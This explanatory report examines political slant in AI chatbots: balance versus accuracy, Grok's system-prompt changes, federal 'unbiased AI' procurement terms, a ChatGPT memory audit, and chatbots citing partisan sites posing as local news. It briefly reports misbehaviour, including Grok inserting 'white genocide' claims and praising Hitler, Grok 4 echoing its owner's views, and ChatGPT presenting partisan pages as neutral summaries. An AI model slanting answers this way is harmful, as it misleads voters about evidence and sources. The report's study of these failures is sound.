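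Some people argue that neutrality requires balance because reasonable people disagree, nobody has appointed AI companies to decide who is right, and a source is useful to a divided public only if both sides trust it. Balance also protects against mistakes, since experts and developers can be wrong about what is settled. Stray and colleagues propose a measurable version of this standard, called maximum equal approval. They first discard any answer if another would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. From the remaining answers, they choose the one with the smallest difference in approval between the two sides.

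| Answer (invented figures) | Approval among supporters of a policy | Approval among opponents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% |
| B | 66% | 64% |
| C | 50% | 50% |

Both sides like answer C equally, but both prefer B, so C is eliminated. B then beats A because the gap between the two sides is 2 points for B and 40 for A. A refusal that annoys everyone equally therefore doesn't win under this standard.

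The researchers tested it with 7,434 Americans and 20 issues, including abortion and gun control. Answers with a short paragraph for each side met the standard most often. On average, the two sides' approval of these answers differed by less than 5%. Approval was less than 10% lower than for answers that took people's own side, so a chatbot seems to lose little popularity by being balanced. The study deliberately used questions of value, so it provides no evidence that balance is the right standard for questions of fact.

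The other view is that neutrality requires accuracy. A model that gives climate scientists and people who deny warming a paragraph each may satisfy more readers, but it misleads them about the evidence. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, call this risk "both-sidesism", and add that the quality of information may differ between political viewpoints. Hagendorff argues more strongly that giving fringe claims equal weight makes an answer less honest. On this view, a model should follow the evidence and should not owe equal space to a party that rejects it.

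The argument for accuracy is convincing on factual questions, such as whether the climate is warming, and the argument for balance is convincing on questions that facts alone can't settle, such as how much a cleaner atmosphere is worth.

Many political questions involve both facts and values. Someone who asks whether a carbon tax is a good idea needs to know how it would affect emissions and household budgets, and then has to weigh one against the other. An answer that describes only the emissions could be slanted even if every sentence is accurate, and giving each side a paragraph would not rule out a false figure. A fair answer would have to include the figures that matter to each side and get them right.

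Fisher and colleagues argue that complete neutrality is impossible, because moderate views are political positions too and silence can favour whoever is already stronger. They give the example of a chatbot that is asked how much of a budget should go to schools and evades the question by stating the current share. The figure may be correct, but some readers will take it as a recommendation to leave spending where it is.

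To avoid counting accuracy as slant, researchers could score questions of fact against the evidence and questions of value for balance, and publish the two results separately. But people also disagree about which questions are factual. Whether immigration lowers wages is a question of fact, but if economists' estimates differ, an accurate answer gives the range. A reader who is sure of one end of that range may well call the answer slanted.

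## Instructions, user memory and web pages added after training

A chatbot's slant can change overnight without new training. Its developer can rewrite the system prompt, its memory can supply facts about the user, and a web search can bring in pages the model never saw in training. Researchers can often switch one of these on or off and compare the answers.

### Grok's instructions

The best-documented changes are to Grok on X, Elon Musk's social network. In May 2025, Grok kept bringing up the right-wing claim of "white genocide" in South Africa when nobody had asked about it. xAI blamed "an unauthorized modification" and promised to publish Grok's system prompts, as NBC News reported in *Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot, seems to get right-wing update*.

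The New York Times later measured the effect of such changes. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, using the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* covers what happened after xAI withdrew one of the prompts.

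| Date in 2025 | Change to the instructions | Grok's answers |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July | Don't shy away from "politically incorrect" claims; assume that subjective viewpoints in the media are biased | Further right; within days, Grok also praised Hitler on X |
| Soon afterwards | xAI withdraws the "politically incorrect" line | Clearly further left |
| 11 July | Act more independently; don't "blindly trust" sources such as the mainstream media | Further right on more than half of the questions |

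The July instructions were not openly partisan, and Fortune (2025) notes that they still required politically incorrect claims to be substantiated. But they changed what Grok presented as fact. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics" under the system prompt of 16 May. Under the 6 July prompt, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents, a change too large to be explained by seven weeks of new events.

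Musk had complained about Grok's answers on this subject in June and promised to fix them. WUSF (2025), a public radio station, describes a similar case in which Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and Grok's answer changed to low fertility rates, one of his concerns.

The shift was less uniform than these examples suggest. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the Times's finding that by 11 July, answers to about a third of the questions had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. Suppose 22 of the 41 answers moved right and 14 moved left. If each of those 36 were equally likely to move either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about a quarter of the time. The count alone is therefore weak evidence of a general shift right, though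 it ignores how far each answer moved. The pattern by subject, with rightward shifts mainly on government and the economy, looks less like chance.

The Times also tested "Unprompted Grok", a business version that lacks X's editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT or Gemini. This is good evidence that the instructions caused much of the public version's slant. The difference between the versions may also help explain why Hall's raters placed Grok furthest left at about the same time. Researchers usually test models through the access that companies sell to developers, and if Hall's team did so, its raters judged Grok without X's instructions.

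Slant can also enter without an instruction to take a side. According to an xAI statement quoted by Willison (2025), the company's new Grok 4 model sometimes repeated Musk's opinions because, when a user asked "What do you think?", it reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the subject. The model had apparently learned this habit in training, but the slant came from what it found in the search. To fix this, xAI added a line to the system prompt telling Grok to base its answers on independent analysis.

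Brookings found that Grok was the only one of seven chatbots that had changed noticeably in response to politics in Washington. The Times's measurements cover only 2025. xAI has released new models since then, so differences between Grok's 2025 and 2026 results could come from training as well as from instructions.

### Neutrality as a condition of federal contracts

The US government has tried to control slant through its contracts. The Trump administration's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (23 July 2025) allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that it is nonpartisan and doesn't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order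 does not regulate the chatbots that companies sell to the public.

The order's idea of neutrality is somewhat one-sided. DEI is the only dogma it names, and all three of its examples involve models erring in a progressive direction, such as an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures. The order also says developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's output, which would not obviously cover an unintended lean that a model picked up from its pretraining text.

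Judgements that the user asks for or can readily find out about are exempt. A vendor can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing its system prompt, and xAI publishes Grok's. A vendor that disclosed a partisan instruction might therefore satisfy the rule on disclosure, but its model would still have to be a neutral tool.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned the order into instructions for agencies in December 2025. Under OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), every new contract for a language model has to include the two principles, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Vendors must supply basic documentation and a way for users to report biased output. For riskier uses, an agency can also request:

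- the system prompt
- the results of bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics
- features that make the model cite its sources
- details of any changes that a reseller has made to another company's model

The guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it. Hickok (2026), writing for the legal website Lawfare, objects that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves and does too little about existing contracts.

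The order and the guidance hold the vendor responsible for slant. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor didn't correct a violation, the vendor pays for removing the model. But many vendors only resell a model and can't inspect its training data or retrain it. Agencies have since disagreed about how much to demand of them. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, has changed its standard twice.

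| Contract terms in 2026 | What the contractor must do about slant |
|---|---|
| GSA, March draft | Make "commercial efforts" to ensure neutrality, including in another company's model |
| Energy Department, May | Ensure that default answers don't promote or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint |
| GSA, June draft | Ensure neutrality, with no allowance for effort |
| GSA, October clause | Use "reasonable efforts" to make the model factual and objective |

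The March terms come from GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The June draft was also the most explicit about causes. It listed training data, fine-tuning, retrieved references, system prompts and other configuration choices, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected to parts of the draft, according to Will (2026) in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

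In the October clause, GSA dropped the ban on partisan judgements and nearly all mention of "unbiased AI principles". *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) also reports that the clause limited a contractor's liability for removal costs to 25% of the affected order. GSA can still test a model for bias and suspend its use at any time. The Pentagon has kept the original language. In a memo of 20 October, it told its purchasing staff that compliance was mandatory and gave them template contract terms (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

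None of these terms sets a threshold for slant or a reference to measure it against. That matters because results depend heavily on the test, as the replication of the Washington Post's test found. GSA's June draft would have let the government test a model without revealing its benchmark in advance, so a contractor could have failed a test it had no way to prepare for.

Meta had already set a similar goal for its Llama 4 models. In a statement quoted by Hagendorff, it wrote that leading models "historically have leaned left" on debated topics and that it aimed to remove bias from its own. Llama 4 Maverick later scored lowest in Anthropic's test of even-handedness, but the score doesn't show whether Meta reduced the left lean.

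### What ChatGPT remembers about the user

A clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) allows a model to take a side if the user explicitly asks for a particular perspective. A chatbot with memory could take a side without such a request. ChatGPT can draw on earlier conversations, so it may have information about a user's job, town or opinions when the user asks about an election.

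Researchers at Princeton University tested the effect of user memory in the last four days before the 2026 midterm elections. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes the audit of 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent the same questions from each participant's account twice with memory on and twice with memory off. The questions covered candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and whom to vote for. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). Neither model was told which answers had used memory.

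ChatGPT rarely gives exactly the same answer twice, so some difference between the settings would appear even if memory did nothing. The researchers therefore calculated

memory effect = average gap between answers with and without memory − average gap between answers in the same setting

Suppose a user's two answers score −2 and −1 with memory, and two others both score 0 without it. The gaps between answers from different settings are 2, 2, 1 and 1, an average of 1.5. The gaps between answers from the same setting are 1 and 0, an average of 0.5. The memory effect is the difference between these averages, 1.0.

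The actual effect was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. This measures the size of the change regardless of its direction. In a separate calculation, the researchers found that memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party, or about 0.08 points. The average would shift by the same amount if one answer in 12 moved by a full point and the rest stayed the same.

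Some answers changed much more. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 without memory and −3 with it, and the second answer recommended the Democratic candidate. The judges found only two such recommendations in 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on.

A Republican in Ohio who cared most about prescription drug costs got an answer rated −1.5 without memory and 0 with it. This shift towards the user's side made the answer more balanced. We therefore can't tell from an average shift towards users' own parties how often memory made answers less neutral.

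The researchers found no substantial difference in tone or in the sources cited, and concluded that the slant came mainly from what the answers emphasised. They inferred this partly by elimination, but it is plausible. If a chatbot's memory includes the fact that a user works at a hospital, it makes sense for its answers to say more about health policy, where one candidate's record may look better.

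The account, the question and the judges stayed the same, so the comparison is good evidence that memory caused the difference. But ChatGPT can often still see a user's name and approximate location with memory off, so the audit may understate the full effect of personalisation. The analysis is also preliminary, and the evidence for a shift towards the user's party (p < 0.05) is weaker than the evidence that memory changes the slant at all (p < 0.001).

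Tam's concern that a model might become partisan once it infers a user's politics therefore has some support, but the average effect is small. Most tests would miss this effect because they run models through developer access, which has no memory of a user.

### Partisan websites cited as local news

Web search can introduce slant that comes from neither the user nor the developer. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, published an audit in Politico magazine on 25 September 2026 as *'Pink Slime' Is Infecting AI Chatbots Ahead of the Midterms*. "Pink slime" is a nickname for partisan websites that pose as independent local newspapers. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes the article's warning that voters receive "partisan talking points in the guise of neutral news summaries".

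NewsGuard collected 168 answers about elections from seven chatbots, and 81 (48.2%) cited at least one partisan news site, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026). Only one answer identified a cited site as partisan.

These figures measure citations rather than slant, and an answer could cite a partisan site for the date of a debate and still be neutral. NewsGuard also chose the questions, so the share could be quite different for ordinary voters' questions, and it sells the kind of source labels that would address the problem. Still, the choice of questions does not easily explain the near-total lack of warnings.

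A month later, NPR found a network that mostly promoted Democrats (Huo 2026, *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*). When NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability, ChatGPT's answer put the Democrat Sean McCann at the top, described his plan as the "most detailed published affordability plan", and linked to a site called the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon had published 16 stories, all about McCann.

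It is one of ten such sites, in a larger group of 37, that each promote one Democrat in a competitive House race. ChatGPT cited at least one of the ten in 19 of its answers, about half of those NPR collected, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). McCann's plan may really have been the most detailed, but a chatbot that ranks candidates by how much material it can find will favour whoever publishes most, even when every page accurately states its origin.

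Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that in an audit by Forum AI, chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time. Because that figure combines three kinds of failure, it doesn't show how many answers were slanted or how many of those were slanted because of a source.

### Who is responsible for a repeated slant

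When a chatbot repeats a partisan page, the page's operator, the search system and the model have each contributed something.

The sites' operators wrote the slanted text and hid its purpose. Renée DiResta, who studies online influence campaigns, told NPR that campaigns can reasonably try to get their message into chatbots' answers, but that posing as a news outlet is deceptive. NPR couldn't find out who ran the sites, so in practice nobody can hold the operators to account.

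The search system gave the model the page. Huo reports that Google's products avoided promoting the same sites. Their existence alone therefore doesn't explain why ChatGPT cited them. OpenAI's search may have ranked them higher, or its model may have been more likely to use them. NPR's test can't distinguish between these explanations because users see only the finished answer.

The model chose the wording. Suppose a site called the Lakeside Courier publishes nothing but praise for a candidate named Jane Doe. A chatbot could use it in several ways:

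| Invented answer | What the reader learns |
|---|---|
| "Doe has the most detailed housing plan." | The claim |
| "According to the Lakeside Courier, Doe has the most detailed housing plan." | The claim, and a name that sounds like a newspaper |
| "The Lakeside Courier, which publishes only articles promoting Doe, describes her housing plan as the most detailed." | The claim, and a reason to check it |

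The first answer presents a partisan site's opinion as the chatbot's own. The second adds a citation but is not much better, and ChatGPT's answer about McCann was roughly like it. A model that reads only one article can't easily write the third answer, because the article may look like ordinary journalism. It would have to check the rest of the site or a list of known partisan sites.

According to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters*, chatbots often cite republished or AI-summarised copies of an article instead of the original. A reader who follows the link may therefore not learn who first published the claim, much as readers of Chinese websites may not recognise a passage from state media.

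The operator is to blame for the deception, but the developer can more easily prevent the slanted answer, since it chooses the search system and trains the model to describe sources. GSA's March draft similarly made the contractor responsible for the whole system, and it required full source attribution, with links and relevant excerpts. The attribution rule would not have been enough here, because ChatGPT did link to the Beacon. Requiring chatbots to describe their sources' politics would help more, but somebody would have to rate the sources, and people would dispute the ratings, as Musk disputes Wikipedia's list.

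### Testing one cause at a time

Researchers can test instructions, memory and web pages separately.

| Possible cause | What to change | What to hold fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The system prompt | Model, questions, memory and search | The New York Times's test of Grok |
| Memory | Memory on or off | Account, questions and instructions | The Princeton audit |
| Web pages | Search on or off, or the pages supplied | Model, questions and instructions | The tests of state media on disputed territories |

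Each version needs several runs, as in the Princeton audit, because a single pair of answers can differ by chance.

Search is the hardest to test, because switching it off removes recent facts along with slanted pages. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a comparison of models' accuracy with and without search. Without search, models scored only about 0.1 to 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Search helped, but inconsistently. In a similar test of slant in answers about a local election, a model without search might know nothing about the candidates and give a bland answer that could look neutral. A better test would keep search on and replace only the partisan pages with neutral ones about the same candidates.

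Changing one thing at a time can also miss effects that need two causes together. Grok's instruction to distrust the mainstream media, for example, would probably matter more when a search had returned newspaper articles to distrust. The result might look like this, with invented figures for how far an answer moves to the right:

| | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral instructions | 0 | 0.1 |
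| Instructions to distrust the media | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The separate effects add up to 0.2, but the combined effect is 0.6. Two thirds of the shift appears only when the instructions and the search are both present, so a researcher would have to test all four combinations to find it.
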